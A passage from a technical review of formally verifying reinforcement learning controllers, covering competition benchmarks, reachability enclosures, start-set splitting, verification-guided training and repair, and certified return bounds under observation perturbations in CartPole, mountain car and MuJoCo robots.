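| Spacecraft docking: stay below a speed limit | 4 | 2 hidden layers of 256 | 40 | Each position coordinate from 70 to 106 m, each velocity within ±0.28 m/s | Unsolved |

The number of state variables predicts difficulty poorly here, since the two hardest benchmarks have only four each. CartPole requires 500 decisions, and Sasaki and colleagues suspect that each pass through the network adds to the error. CORA succeeded only with the start set shrunk to 40% of its width on every axis, or 2.6% of its volume.

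They attribute the docking failure to the property itself. The speed limit is 0.2 m/s plus a small multiple of the distance to the target, which makes it the only nonlinear property in the competition. But JuliaReach proved the same property in 7 seconds after halving the range of start velocities, so nonlinearity can't be the whole explanation. The craft can also start very close to the speed limit. At the nearest corner of the start set, it can begin at 0.396 m/s when the limit is 0.403 m/s, so an enclosure that is 0.01 m/s too wide rules out a proof. Cruise control has a much larger margin, because the cars start at least 26 m further apart than the rule requires.

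In simulation the docking policy appears to obey the limit, but CORA's enclosures grow too large to be useful. Some policies in the competition do fail. Three tools falsified the airplane benchmark by finding a starting state from which the plane leaves its safe region.

The benchmarks and hardware were the same as in 2025, and the sets of verified, falsified and unknown cases were essentially unchanged. The main difference was speed. A rewrite of JuliaReach's libraries cut its running time on a double pendulum problem from 40 minutes to 14.

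### From a pass to a return bound

The enclosures behind a "verified" answer are enough to bound a return. The simplest method, described in the previous section, adds up the worst reward in each step's enclosure.

Suppose the quadrotor's reward at each step is minus its distance from a height of 1. If the height enclosures stay between -0.4 and 1.06 for the first 30 steps, each of those rewards is at least -1.4. If the enclosures then stay in the goal band, from 0.94 to 1.06, each later reward is at least -0.06. The return over 50 steps is therefore at least $-(30 \times 1.4 + 20 \times 0.06) = -43.2$. Using the separate enclosure for each early step would give a higher bound, because the drone climbs during those steps.

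Another method treats the accumulated reward as an extra state variable $R$, with $R_0 = 0$ and

$$R_{t+1} = R_t + \gamma^t r(s_t).$$

After the last step, $R$ is the return, so "the return is at least $b$" becomes an ordinary safety property. A tool that tracks dependencies between variables can then capture how rewards at different steps are related, which avoids some of the slack in the step-by-step sum. The tool must be able to enclose the reward function.

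A verified benchmark may still yield a poor return bound. The quadrotor proof only needs accurate heights at the times the property covers, so its enclosures could be very wide horizontally without affecting the result. If the reward also depended on horizontal position, that width would lower the bound at all 50 steps. However, while loose enclosures can make the proof of a property fail, they only lower a return bound, which can usually still be reported as long as the enclosures remain finite.

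### Why longer, larger and wider problems cost more

**Horizon.** Enclosure errors feed back into the next step, as in the small system at the start, and coupling between coordinates adds more error. If a state with two coordinates rotates by 45 degrees about the origin at every step, a square of possible states keeps its size, but the smallest upright box around the turned square is $\sqrt{2}$ times as wide. A tool that draws a new box at each step therefore overestimates the width 32-fold after ten steps.

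The remedy is to carry linear relations across steps. Early methods often bounded the network first and passed those bounds to a separate tool for the physics. Manganaris and colleagues report that these methods frequently had large enclosure errors. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a newer tool, CLIPPER, with two modes. The fast mode passes boxes from step to step, and the tighter mode bounds later states with linear functions of the start state. The tighter mode also begins with a quick pass using boxes, because the linear bounds need a range for each quantity they relate.

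Linear bound propagation needs an input range for every undecided unit, and the tightest way to get one is a separate backward pass from that unit to the start. Doubling the horizon doubles both the number of units and the average length of a pass, so the work roughly quadruples.

Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, measured about this rate of growth. They timed 20 rounds of training with verification in the loop, on one small region of start states in a lane-following task:

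| Horizon | One analysis over all steps | Analysis in segments |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 9.6 s | 9.4 s |
| 10 steps | 38.1 s | 9.4 s |
| 15 steps | 105.9 s | 17.4 s |
| 20 steps | 185.5 s | 24.8 s |

The segmented version computes a box after a few steps and starts a new analysis from it. This saves time and memory, but each new box discards the relations between coordinates, as in the rotating square.

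**State dimension.** *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) lists the curse of dimensionality as a weakness of reachability analysis, and tries to ease it by combining forward analysis from the start set with backward analysis. The computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables when a tool divides the state space into pieces. A linear enclosure of $n$ state variables, however, needs a table of about $n^2$ numbers, which is manageable even for 72 variables.

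**Width of the start set.** The straight lines that enclose a curve fit it less tightly over a wider range. For $x^2$ on an interval of width $w$, the closest enclosing pair of parallel lines is $w^2/4$ apart, so doubling the width quadruples the gap. A wider range also leaves more ReLU units undecided.

On the quadrotor benchmark, JuliaReach couldn't verify the full start set, but it took only 10 seconds to verify one with a hundredth of the width in each of the six uncertain variables. Covering the full set would take $100^6$, or a trillion, boxes of that size. Verifying them one after another at 10 seconds each would take over 300,000 years, though larger boxes might also work.

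### Splitting the start set into cells

The usual response to a wide start set is to cut it into cells, verify each one separately and take the lowest bound. In the small system, splitting the start interval into equal cells brings the interval bound closer to the true worst case of -1.925:

| Cells | Verified bound for the whole interval | Distance from the true worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | -2.225 | 0.300 |
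| 2 | -2.075 | 0.150 |
| 10 | -1.955 | 0.030 |
| 100 | -1.928 | 0.003 |

Ten times as many cells make the bound ten times tighter here, but this system has only one state variable. Dividing each axis into ten parts gives 100 cells for two variables, 10,000 for four and a trillion for twelve. At a millisecond per cell, these take 0.1 seconds, 10 seconds and nearly 32 years. The cells are independent, so they can run in parallel, but at 50,000 at a time the twelve-variable case would still take twenty million batches.

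In practice, tools split only some axes. An axis on which every start has the same value needs no splitting at all, which is why the twelve-variable quadrotor is feasible. The competition entries used quite different numbers of cells:

| Benchmark | Tool | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | CROWN-Reach | 8 × 8 × 8 × 2 = 1,024 | 3,466 s |
| Double pendulum | CROWN-Reach | 5 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 225 | 67 s |
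| Double pendulum | JuliaReach | 2 × 2 × 3 × 6 = 72 | 825 s |
| Navigation, standard policy | CROWN-Reach | 40 × 16 = 640 | 135 s |
| Navigation, set-trained policy | CROWN-Reach | 5 × 5 = 25 | 22 s |

The navigation policies come from the Munich work on set-based training. The set-trained policy needed 25 cells, compared with 640 for the standard one, so training can reduce the amount of splitting. A better enclosure can also reduce splitting. CORA proved the quadrotor property about a hundred times faster than CROWN-Reach, which used 1,024 cells.

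Alpha-beta-CROWN splits only the cells that are still unproved, a procedure called branch and bound. A fixed grid also divides cells that are already easy to prove, which wastes computation. Li and colleagues describe a rule for choosing which axis to split. If the lower bound on a cell is the linear function $a_1 x_1 + \dots + a_n x_n + b$, the tool splits the axis with the largest product of $|a_i|$ and the cell's width along that axis. For example, with slopes of 3 and 0.2 and widths of 0.1 and 1, the products are 0.3 and 0.2, so the tool splits the first axis even though the cell is ten times as wide along the second. The choice of axis affects only the speed, because every resulting cell still needs its own proof.

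A claim about the whole start set requires every cell to pass, which is far more demanding than a high success rate. In the lane-following task, Wu and colleagues tested a policy from an existing safe-training method and verified it for 80 steps on 99.8% of the start regions, but for only 7 steps on the whole start set. Some simulated starts broke the safety rules within 80 steps, so no tool could have proved the 80-step claim for the whole set.

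For returns, the bound for the whole set is the bound for its worst cell. Even with two state variables, the number of cells can be large, and a study of the mountain car task uses 16,384. When full coverage takes too much computation, a random sample of starting states can support a weaker claim about most of them.

### Training policies for longer verified horizons

In 2024, Wu and colleagues trained policies so that they could be proved safe over a longer horizon. They replaced the equations of motion with small neural networks (two layers of 6 to 16 units each) so that alpha-beta-CROWN could analyse the policy and the physics together. The proofs therefore apply to these networks and not to the original equations.

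Training begins with a policy from an ordinary safe-training method and a grid of start cells. The program trains for safety at step 1, then step 2, and so on. At each stage it encloses the states each cell can reach and penalises enclosures that overlap an unsafe region. It also stores cells that came close to an unsafe region at earlier steps and keeps training on them, so that training for step 30 doesn't undo the proof for step 10.

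Some cells usually remain unproved. The program groups these by the obstacle or limit involved and fine-tunes a separate copy of the policy for each group. When an episode starts, the controller looks up which copy has a proof for that start. On the three-dimensional drone, a single policy covered 74.7% of the start regions, and the additional copies covered the rest.

The resulting horizons, for every state in the start set, were much longer than those of five existing methods:

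| Task | State variables | Verified steps | Longest for an existing method | Average reward | Best average for an existing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 | 214 | 383 |
| Car avoiding moving obstacles | 4 | 50 | 13 | 401 | 393 |
| Planar drone, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 | 401 | 411 |
| Planar drone, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 | 364 | 374 |
| Three-dimensional drone | 12 | 15 | 4 | 122 | 145 |

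Obtaining the safety proof lowered the average reward by more than 40% in lane following, but only slightly in the car and planar drone tasks. These rewards are averages over ten episodes, and the work doesn't prove a lower bound on them. The comparison of horizons also favours the new method, since the other methods don't train for verification.

The proofs still cover only a small part of each 500-step episode. For the three-dimensional drone, 15 steps is 0.3 seconds of flight. Wu and colleagues simulated ten million starts for each task and found no safety violation by their policies over the full 500 steps. This is strong evidence, though not proof, that the policies remain safe after step 15.

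### Parallel computation on graphics processors

More recent work uses the fact that cells are independent, and Li and colleagues report that alpha-beta-CROWN can process tens of thousands of them at once on a graphics processor. To compute a numerical bound, it keeps splitting cells until a time limit, 360 seconds by default, and then outputs the best bound found. This works well for bounding returns, because even an unfinished search produces a valid bound. Their tutorial contains no timings for long horizons, but in the competition CROWN-Reach, which the same research group built on the same kind of bound propagation, took a few seconds on easy problems and almost an hour on the quadrotor. The tutorial also reports that a planar-drone model was five times faster to verify after training on the verifier's bounds than after training on counterexamples.

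Shen and Chou redesigned the enclosure for graphics processors. Ordinary Taylor models can have any number of polynomial terms, which makes them awkward to process in parallel. Their tool, DiffReach (May 2026), limits each model to a fixed table of coefficients plus an error interval, so the same matrix operations can process many enclosures at once. It also passes linear relations between the network and the physics without turning them into boxes.

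Their largest test involved six drones with spring-like coupling and 72 state variables, over 100 steps (2 simulated seconds). The computation took about 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.14 for one drone with 12 variables. On the position axes, the enclosures were on average 1.37 times as wide as the range covered by 100,000 simulated runs. Those runs may have missed extreme states, so the true excess is probably smaller. But the initial uncertainty was only 0.05 in each position and velocity, an eighth of that in the competition's quadrotor benchmark. The test shows that enclosures can be computed quickly for many state variables when the start set is narrow.

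Splitting helped much more in some systems than in others. In one test, eight cells reduced the volume of the enclosures by 70%, while the run time rose from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds. On a robot arm with ten joints and 40 state variables, 512 cells narrowed the horizontal range of the arm's tip by only 13%, from 0.84 to 0.74. Simulated runs covered 0.48. The uncertainty was in the ten joint velocities, and 512 cells are only enough to halve the ranges of nine of them once.

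Long horizons remain difficult even with this speed. For a drone with a neural controller, Shen and Chou compared the volume of the enclosures with the volume that simulated runs covered. The median ratio was 1.9 at the original horizon and 18.6 at five times its length. These figures exclude the 42% of cases in which the enclosure became infinite. Splitting the three orientation angles into eight cells reduced the ratio to 6.2 and the share of infinite cases to 24%. An infinite enclosure can leave the return without a lower bound, for example when the reward is minus the distance to a target.

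## CartPole and mountain car: near-perfect averages, much weaker proofs

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) verifies decision trees instead of neural networks. A decision tree chooses an action through a series of yes/no questions, each about a single quantity, such as whether the pole's angle is below 0.03. These questions divide the state space into boxes, and the tree takes one fixed action in each box. A verifier can follow such a policy almost exactly, which makes it easier to tell whether a gap between the average return and the proven bound comes from a real weakness in the policy or from loose enclosures.

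### Safe steps as a bound on return

CartPole is a game in which a policy balances a pole on a cart. Under the rules on the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page, the policy pushes the cart left or right at every step and earns one point per step. The episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. The four state variables are the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Each starts at a random value between -0.05 and 0.05.

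A proof that the pole stays up for 27 steps therefore guarantees a return of at least 27 (strictly 28, because the step that ends the episode also earns a point). The bound holds for every start the benchmark can produce. König and colleagues checked only the first 200 steps, so even a complete proof would have guaranteed only 200 of the 500 points.

They trained 53 policies with two methods and picked three from each method that averaged at least 490 points over 30 episodes. All six still averaged close to 500 over 1,000 episodes. The verifier couldn't prove 200 safe steps for any of them, and for one it proved only 27.

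### A failure that 1,000 episodes would miss

For two of the six policies, König and colleagues found actual episodes that fail before step 200. One of these policies failed from only 12 of 100 million randomly sampled starts, a rate of $p = 1.2 \times 10^{-7}$, or about one in 8.3 million. The chance of seeing at least one failure in $n$ episodes is $1 - (1-p)^n$:

| Episodes | Chance of seeing a failure |
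|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.012% |
| 1 million | 11% |
| 5.8 million | 50% |
| 25 million | 95% |

An evaluation on 1,000 episodes would miss the failure about 8,300 times out of 8,301. The last row comes from solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which gives $n \approx 3.0/p$. Because the estimate of $p$ rests on only twelve failures, the number of episodes needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 48 million.

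The failures also lower the average by less than 0.0001 in total, since each one reduces the reward by at most 500 points. But the true worst case for this policy is below 200, while its average is at least 490, so at least 290 points of the gap are a real drop in reward.

König and colleagues report no failing episode for the other four policies, so their gaps could come from rare failures, loose analysis or both. One of the two training methods teaches a tree to imitate a neural network, and a search over 100 million starts found rare failures in 20 of the 21 trees trained this way.

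### How the verifier follows a tree

The verifier starts with one box that contains every possible start. At each step it does the following:

1. It cuts every box along the tree's boundaries, so that the policy takes a single action throughout each piece.
2. It applies the equations of motion to each piece with interval arithmetic and encloses the result in a new box.
3. It deletes duplicates, and any box that lies inside another box reached by the same action. This loses nothing, because the larger box covers the same states.
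4. It checks whether any box extends into the failure region. If one does, the count of safe steps ends at the previous step.

Cutting removes the kind of error that interval analysis made in the small system, where the state begins in [0.9, 1.1]. Suppose a tree applies the action -0.6 when the state is above 1 and -0.4 otherwise. The lower piece, [0.9, 1], moves to [0.5, 0.6], and the upper piece, [1, 1.1], moves to [0.4, 0.5]. Together they give [0.4, 0.6], which is exact. Without the cut, interval analysis would combine every state with every action and get [0.3, 0.7].

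The drawback is that the number of boxes grows. A box that touches several of the tree's regions splits into several pieces, and each piece may split again at the next step. The verifier never merges boxes, so on CartPole it eventually runs out of memory.

The boxes also remain somewhat loose. König and colleagues tested 18,581 CartPole boxes and found that a single step typically made a box at most 0.02% wider than the smallest box around the true set of next states. Even that smallest box can have corners that no episode reaches. The excess also builds up from step to step, because a box that slightly overlaps a neighbouring region produces an extra piece, which then moves under a different action.

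The verifier uses zonotopes for mountain car because the car's position and velocity depend strongly on each other, but it can't cut zonotopes exactly along the tree's boundaries.

### Turning counterexamples into training starts

When the proof fails, the verifier has found a box that extends into the failure region. Training from there would be useless, since the pole has already fallen, so the verifier uses its record of past actions to trace the failing part of the box back 10 steps in CartPole. In mountain car it goes back all 200 steps, because a mistake at the beginning may be what made the car arrive too late.

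The policy then trains further with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Half of the training episodes start in one of the traced regions, and half start normally so that the policy can still handle ordinary starts. Every traced region is equally likely to be chosen, regardless of size. The verifier checks the new policy, and the loop repeats. In CartPole, a new policy replaces the old one only if the verifier can prove at least as many safe steps for it.

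This drastically changes what the policy trains on. One round lasts 100,000 steps, or about 500 episodes of 200 steps. With normal starts and a failure rate of one in 8.3 million, a failing start would appear less than once in 10,000 rounds. With traced starts, half of the episodes begin in the regions where the proof failed.

To measure the benefit, König and colleagues ran the same loop with all training episodes beginning from normal starts. This baseline also verifies every new policy and rejects those with shallower proofs, so only the starting points of the training episodes differ.

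### CartPole: longer proofs, lower averages

The CartPole experiment had 48 runs per method. These are the mean results:

| | Before | After, normal starts | After, counterexample starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified safe steps | 63.8 | at least 85.2 | at least 92.7 |
| Average return | 496 | 477 | 423 |

With counterexamples, the policies reached 85.1 verified steps after two rounds, while the baseline needed ten rounds. After three rounds, the counterexample version was ahead in 26 of the 48 pairs and behind in 5. Later comparisons are less informative because 40 of the 48 runs with counterexamples and 26 of the 48 without stopped when the verifier ran out of memory. In those runs, the true number of safe steps may be higher than the verified number. No run produced a proof for all 200 steps.

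The starting figure of 63.8 also depends on which policies were included. König and colleagues left out 13 training runs in which the verifier ran out of memory before finding any possible failure of the policy.

The gap between the average and the bound shrank by roughly 102 points, from about 432 to at most 330. The fall in the average accounts for 73 of those points, and a better guarantee for only 29. König and colleagues suggest that the average likely fell because the additional training episodes end at step 200, while the return counts 500 steps. If so, the loss isn't inherent to training for safety, and longer training episodes might avoid it. The median return after training was 492, so most of the drop comes from a minority of policies that got much worse.

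Looseness also affects the number of verified steps. For 18 policies, König and colleagues took the part of the start set that led to the first possible failure, cut it into 16 smaller boxes and ran the verification on each one. In 16 of 21 cases, every smaller box stayed safe beyond the step at which the original proof had failed. A count of 27 or 64 safe steps is therefore a valid lower bound, but the policy may stay safe for considerably more steps even in the worst case.

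### Mountain car: proofs close to the average

In mountain car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it can climb the hill on the right. According to the Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car Continuous* page, the reward is 100 for reaching the top, minus 0.1 times the square of the action at every step. The car starts at rest, at a position between -0.6 and -0.4.

König and colleagues tried to prove that the car always reaches the top within 200 steps. If the actions stay between -1 and 1, such a proof also bounds the return, because 200 steps cost at most 20 points:

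$$100 - 0.1 \times 200 = 80.$$

Without any proof, the bound would be -99.9, the return of a car that uses full force for all 999 steps of an episode and never reaches the goal.

They divided the range of start positions, the only quantity that varies between starts, into 16,384 cells. At first, the verifier could prove the property for 55.7% of the cells on average, and it could not prove it for every cell of any policy. After at most five rounds of training on counterexamples, it proved the property for every cell in 53 of 60 runs. The average return rose from 84 to 92, so in the fully proved runs the guarantee of 80 is typically only about 12 points below the average.

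The baseline did nearly as well, with 46 complete proofs out of 60 and the same average return of 92. Most of the improvement therefore came from further training and from keeping only policies that verified better. The proof failed for 44% of the start cells, so ordinary sampling already found plenty of bad starts, which is probably why counterexamples helped less here.

### Real failures or loose analysis?

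To check whether the unproved mountain car cells contained real failures, König and colleagues repeated the verification with a coarser grid of 1,024 cells for each of six policies and simulated 1,024 episodes from every cell. The verifier left 2,737 cells unproved. In 2,698 of these (98.6%), at least one car missed the deadline. Loose analysis could explain only the other 39.

The results on two grid sizes also suggest that loose enclosures did not cause many of the failed proofs. The verifier proved 55.5% of the cells on the coarse grid and 55.7% on a grid 16 times finer. If loose enclosures had been a common cause of failure, the finer grid should have raised the percentage more.

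The car fails this test if it has not reached the top by step 200, even if it gets there later. No episode can earn more than 100 points, so an average return of 84 means the car reached the top in at least 84% of episodes. Many of the failing starts must therefore lead to late arrivals, which lose some reward but still earn the 100 points for reaching the top.

### Does a one-in-eight-million failure matter?

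König and colleagues argue that probabilistic guarantees are never sufficient where safety is critical. Marzari and colleagues note that tests alone cannot rule out failures under rare conditions. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) warns that ordinary sampling can miss failures entirely and so lead people to deploy unsafe systems. It proposes searching for situations where the system is likely to fail, while still estimating how often they occur. On a simulated humanoid and a driving task, this method found failures orders of magnitude faster than random sampling.

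The opposing view is that requiring a guarantee for every case is too strict. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) argues that when nobody is attacking the system, a failure on a highly unlikely input may be acceptable in practice, and proposes proving robustness with high probability instead. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) similarly argues that training for the worst case makes a system overly conservative.

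Statistical guarantees are weaker than mathematical proofs but can cover far more cases. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026), the statistically verified region of safe operation was 6.14 times as large as a mathematically certified one on CartPole and 224 times as large for a three-dimensional quadrotor. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) considers probabilistic guarantees more feasible for complex systems but cautions that they may miss rare events.

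The CartPole results suggest that whether a failure rate is acceptable depends mostly on how often the policy runs and how much harm a failure does. At this rate, a machine that starts 1,000 episodes a day would fail about once in 23 years, and ten thousand such machines would have about 1.2 failures a day in total. That is negligible if a failure loses a few hundred points in a game, but not if it injures someone.

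The rate also depends on starts being uniformly distributed. A real machine might start near the failing states much more often, and an attacker could make it start there every time. In either case the figure of one in 8.3 million no longer applies, but a proof that covers every start still holds. Where starts really are random and failures do little harm, a statistical guarantee is probably the better use of effort. It needs a large sample, though, because 1,000 episodes without a failure show only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, which is 25,000 times the CartPole policy's rate.

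### Other proofs for CartPole

In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama trained a decision tree to imitate a neural network on a version of CartPole where the cart also has to move to the right. A tree with one question and two possible answers earned the maximum return of 200. Using a linear approximation of the physics, a solver proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up for the first 10 steps, so the guaranteed return was about 10 out of 200. All six policies that König and colleagues selected also pass a 10-step check, including the two with confirmed failures at later steps.

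The 2018 work also contains an early example of repair. On a simplified version of the video game Pong, a tree had a perfect average over 50 episodes, but the solver found a start from which the paddle oscillates and misses the ball. Bastani and colleagues fixed this by hand, adding one question at the top of the tree, and then proved that the new policy never loses. They suggested automatic repair as future work.

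The number of steps alone is a poor way to compare CartPole proofs, because the start sets and the models differ. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) proves that a small neural network with memory keeps the pole balanced forever, but only when the cart starts at the centre of the track with the pole upright, and only for a piecewise-linear approximation of the physics. In the 2026 competition, CORA verified a neural network over 500 decisions on another version of the task, from a start set with about a tenth of the volume.

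| Proof | Policy | Starts | Proved duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Tree | All four variables within ±0.05 | 10 steps |
| *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* | Neural network with memory | Centre of the track, pole upright | Unlimited |
| CORA, 2026 competition | Neural network | Position and angle within ±0.04, velocities within ±0.02 | 500 decisions |
| König and colleagues | Trees | All four variables within ±0.05 | At least 92.7 steps on average |

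### Repairing neural controllers without retraining

Retraining a controller to fix one failure can introduce another. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) instead changes a neural controller only where the proof fails. Its controllers are networks of small lookup tables, trained by gradient descent like other neural networks. Each controller rounds its inputs, so it takes a single action throughout each cell of a fine grid, much as a decision tree does.

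The repair program encloses the reachable states step by step. When an enclosure touches the unsafe region, the program searches for a safe action in that cell. If there is none, as when a car is already going too fast to brake, it goes back one decision and searches again. A solver then chooses one action for each affected cell so that the fixes for different failures don't conflict, and the verifier checks the repaired controller.

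On a cruise control task, this produced safety proofs for all five controllers. The proofs have no time limit because the set of reachable states eventually stops growing. The mean reward also rose from 2,434 to 3,861. When Kresse and colleagues instead fine-tuned conventional neural networks for 200,000 further steps, none became completely safe, even in simulation.

Kresse and colleagues also trained and repaired their own controllers for a spacecraft docking task based on the benchmark that no tool solved in the competition. They proved that the craft docks safely from a larger start region, which took more than 850 steps. Before the repair, one of the three controllers was safe in only 75.9% of simulated episodes from that region. The repair changed less than 0.001% of its cells, and its average reward went from 3.00 to 3.06. The other two controllers' average rewards didn't change. The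 paper proves safety in these tasks but doesn't derive a bound on the return.

In a third task, a car has to steer around two obstacles. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated episodes, but the proof failed at the third step. Changing the controller in 39 cells allowed the proof to be completed, and the repair took 42 seconds. Simulated cars almost never reach some of those cells, and Kresse and colleagues leave open whether the original controller had rare failures there or the enclosures were too loose. Simulating many episodes from each suspicious cell, as König and colleagues did for mountain car, could help settle the question.

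## Simulated robots certified through a learned model

Most of the proofs so far start from equations of motion that a program can analyze. Verification tools don't support the dynamics of MuJoCo, the simulator that runs the standard benchmark robots, so the Munich group could not compute a bound for Hopper. *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) trains a neural network to imitate the simulator and verifies the policy against that network. Its method, CAROL, computes lower bounds on the return for Hopper, HalfCheetah, the two-legged Walker2d and the four-legged Ant. As in the Munich work, the disturbance consists of observation errors of up to a perturbation radius $\epsilon$ at every step.

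### A certified episode, step by step

CAROL builds on model-based policy optimization (MBPO), an algorithm that learns a model of the environment and trains the policy largely on episodes simulated in that model. The model predicts the next state and the reward from a state and an action. Because the model is a neural network, a verifier can pass sets through it as it does through the policy.

The certification runs as follows:

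1. Draw a start state at random from the benchmark's distribution.
2. Widen the enclosure of the robot's state by $\epsilon$ in every direction, to cover everything the policy might observe.
3. Pass this set through the policy, which gives an enclosure of the actions.
4. Pass the states and actions through the model, which gives enclosures of the next state and the reward.
5. Widen both results by $\varepsilon_E$, an allowance for the model's prediction error.
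6. Add the lowest reward in the enclosure to a running total, and go back to step 2 until the horizon.
7. Do all of this for $N$ starts and average the totals.

If the model's predictions include random noise, the procedure draws the noise first and then encloses all observation errors for that draw. This is equivalent to assuming an adversary who knows the noise in advance. A real adversary would know less and could do no more damage, so this assumption can only lower the bound.

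The small system from the first section shows how much the fifth step can cost. Let it start at exactly 1, with an observation error of up to 0.1 and a model error of up to 0.02 at each step:

| Case | Return |
|---|---|
| No errors | -1.75 |
| Worst case with observation errors only | -1.875 |
| Worst case with observation and model errors | -1.925 |
| Interval bound with both | -1.995 |

The gap between the undisturbed return and the bound now has three parts. Observation errors can actually lower the return by 0.125, and loose interval analysis lowers the bound by another 0.07. The remaining 0.05 allows for error in the learned model of the physics, and only a more accurate model can reduce it.

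### Training for a better bound

During training, CAROL repeatedly collects data in the simulator, refits the model and updates the policy. The loss includes a penalty on the difference between the policy's predicted return without an attack and the lower bound on its return under attack. The penalty's weight rises while this difference exceeds a chosen limit and falls once the difference is below it.

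Yang and colleagues use plain intervals for this because they are fast and easy to differentiate, then compute the final certificates with CROWN, a form of linear bound propagation. Each training step takes about twice as long as in MBPO. The penalty covers only one step ahead, although the certificates cover several. Like the Munich penalty on the width of the action set, it therefore depends on small errors at each step adding up to small errors over the episode.

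### The proved part and the sampled part

For each start, the proof gives a single-scenario guarantee. If the model's error stays within the allowance at every step, no sequence of observation errors up to $\epsilon$ can push the return below the computed total.

The set of starts and the allowance $\varepsilon_E$ also come from samples. Averaging over $N$ starts estimates the expected return under attack, so the return from a particular start may be lower. To set the allowance, Yang and colleagues train each model on 80% of their data and measure its errors on the remaining 20%. They choose $\varepsilon_E$ to cover the errors of 90% of the predictions, which leaves 10% with larger errors.

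Their Theorem 1 combines the proofs and the samples into a single bound. Let $R$ be the expected return under the worst adversary and $\hat{R}^{\#}$ the average of the $N$ certified totals. The following bound fails with a probability of at most $\delta$:

$$R \;\ge\; \hat{R}^{\#} \;-\; \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\delta N}} \;-\; \bigl(1-(1-\delta_E)^T\bigr)\,C.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the certified total across random rollouts, $\delta_E$ is the share of predictions outside the allowance, $T$ is the horizon, and $C$ limits how much a bad prediction can lower the reward.

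### The sampling term

The first deduction comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to be from its expected value. At 95% confidence, $1/\sqrt{\delta}$ is about 4.47, so the deduction is 0.89 standard deviations for 25 starts and 0.45 for 100. Reducing it to 0.1 takes 2,000 starts. Certifying more starts can make the deduction arbitrarily small, but halving it takes four times as many.

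The formula uses the true standard deviation, which is unknown. An estimate from the same 25 starts can be badly wrong if rare starts are much worse than the rest. For example, suppose all starts have the same certified total except one in 1,000, whose total is 1,000 points lower. The true standard deviation is then about 32 points, and the deduction for 25 starts is 28. But a sample of 25 has a 97.5% chance of including none of the low starts, which would make the estimated deduction zero. A strict guarantee would need a further assumption, such as a known range for the certified totals.

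### The model-error term

The second deduction does not depend on $N$. Its first factor, $1-(1-\delta_E)^T$, is the chance that at least one of $T$ predictions falls outside the allowance:

| Share of predictions outside the allowance | 10 steps | 20 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, as in the experiments | 0.65 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.63 |

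A larger allowance reduces this factor, but it also widens the enclosures at every step and so lowers $\hat{R}^{\#}$.

Even these figures are optimistic. Multiplying the success rates assumes that each prediction has at most a 10% chance of failing, whatever happened at earlier steps. The held-out data give only an average failure rate over the states in the test set. The model might fail mostly when a foot hits the ground, for instance, and an attack might steer the robot toward states where the model predicts poorly. If the average rate holds at each step but failures can depend on each other in any way, the safe calculation is to add the rates, which gives a total of 100% at ten steps.

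The constant $C$ covers the cases in which a prediction does fail. Yang and colleagues assume that the model's error never exceeds some maximum $d_E$, for any state and action. They also use Lipschitz constants, which limit how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input: $L_r$ for the reward, $L_\pi$ for the policy and $L_E$ for the model. Their result is

$$C = L_r\,(1+L_\pi)\,d_E \sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\bigl(1+q+\dots+q^{\,i-1}\bigr), \qquad q = L_E L_\pi,$$

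where the bracket is zero for $i=0$. The number $q$ describes how much an error grows from one step to the next, and it largely determines the size of $C$:

| Growth per step, $q$ | Sum for 10 steps | Sum for 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 45 | 190 |
| 2 | 1,013 | 1,048,555 |

The printed value of $q$ is too small. An error in the state affects the next state both through the policy's action and directly through the physics, but $L_E L_\pi$ includes only the first effect. Consider a policy that ignores its observations, so that $L_\pi = 0$, on a system whose state doubles at every step. The printed formula gives $q = 0$ and a sum of 9 over ten steps, but errors double along with the state, so the correct sum is 1,013. Replacing $q$ with $L_E(1+L_\pi)$ repairs the proof but makes $C$ larger.

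A more practical problem is that $d_E$ is the largest error over all states and actions, which no finite test set can establish. The paper gives no numerical value for $d_E$ or $C$. The "certified performance" in its charts is $\hat{R}^{\#}$, which includes the allowance for model error at every step but is not the lower bound in Theorem 1, because neither deduction has been made.

The appendix has a version for deterministic environments with discrete states, which replaces $C$ with the largest possible loss, $T(r_{\max}-r_{\min})$, where $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest possible rewards. As printed, this version deducts the full amount, so the bound can never exceed $T r_{\min}$, which every policy is already guaranteed to earn. But the proof supports multiplying the loss by the failure factor. With rewards between 0 and 1, ten steps and a 10% failure rate, this gives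 a deduction of 6.5 points out of a possible 10.

### Results on the four robots

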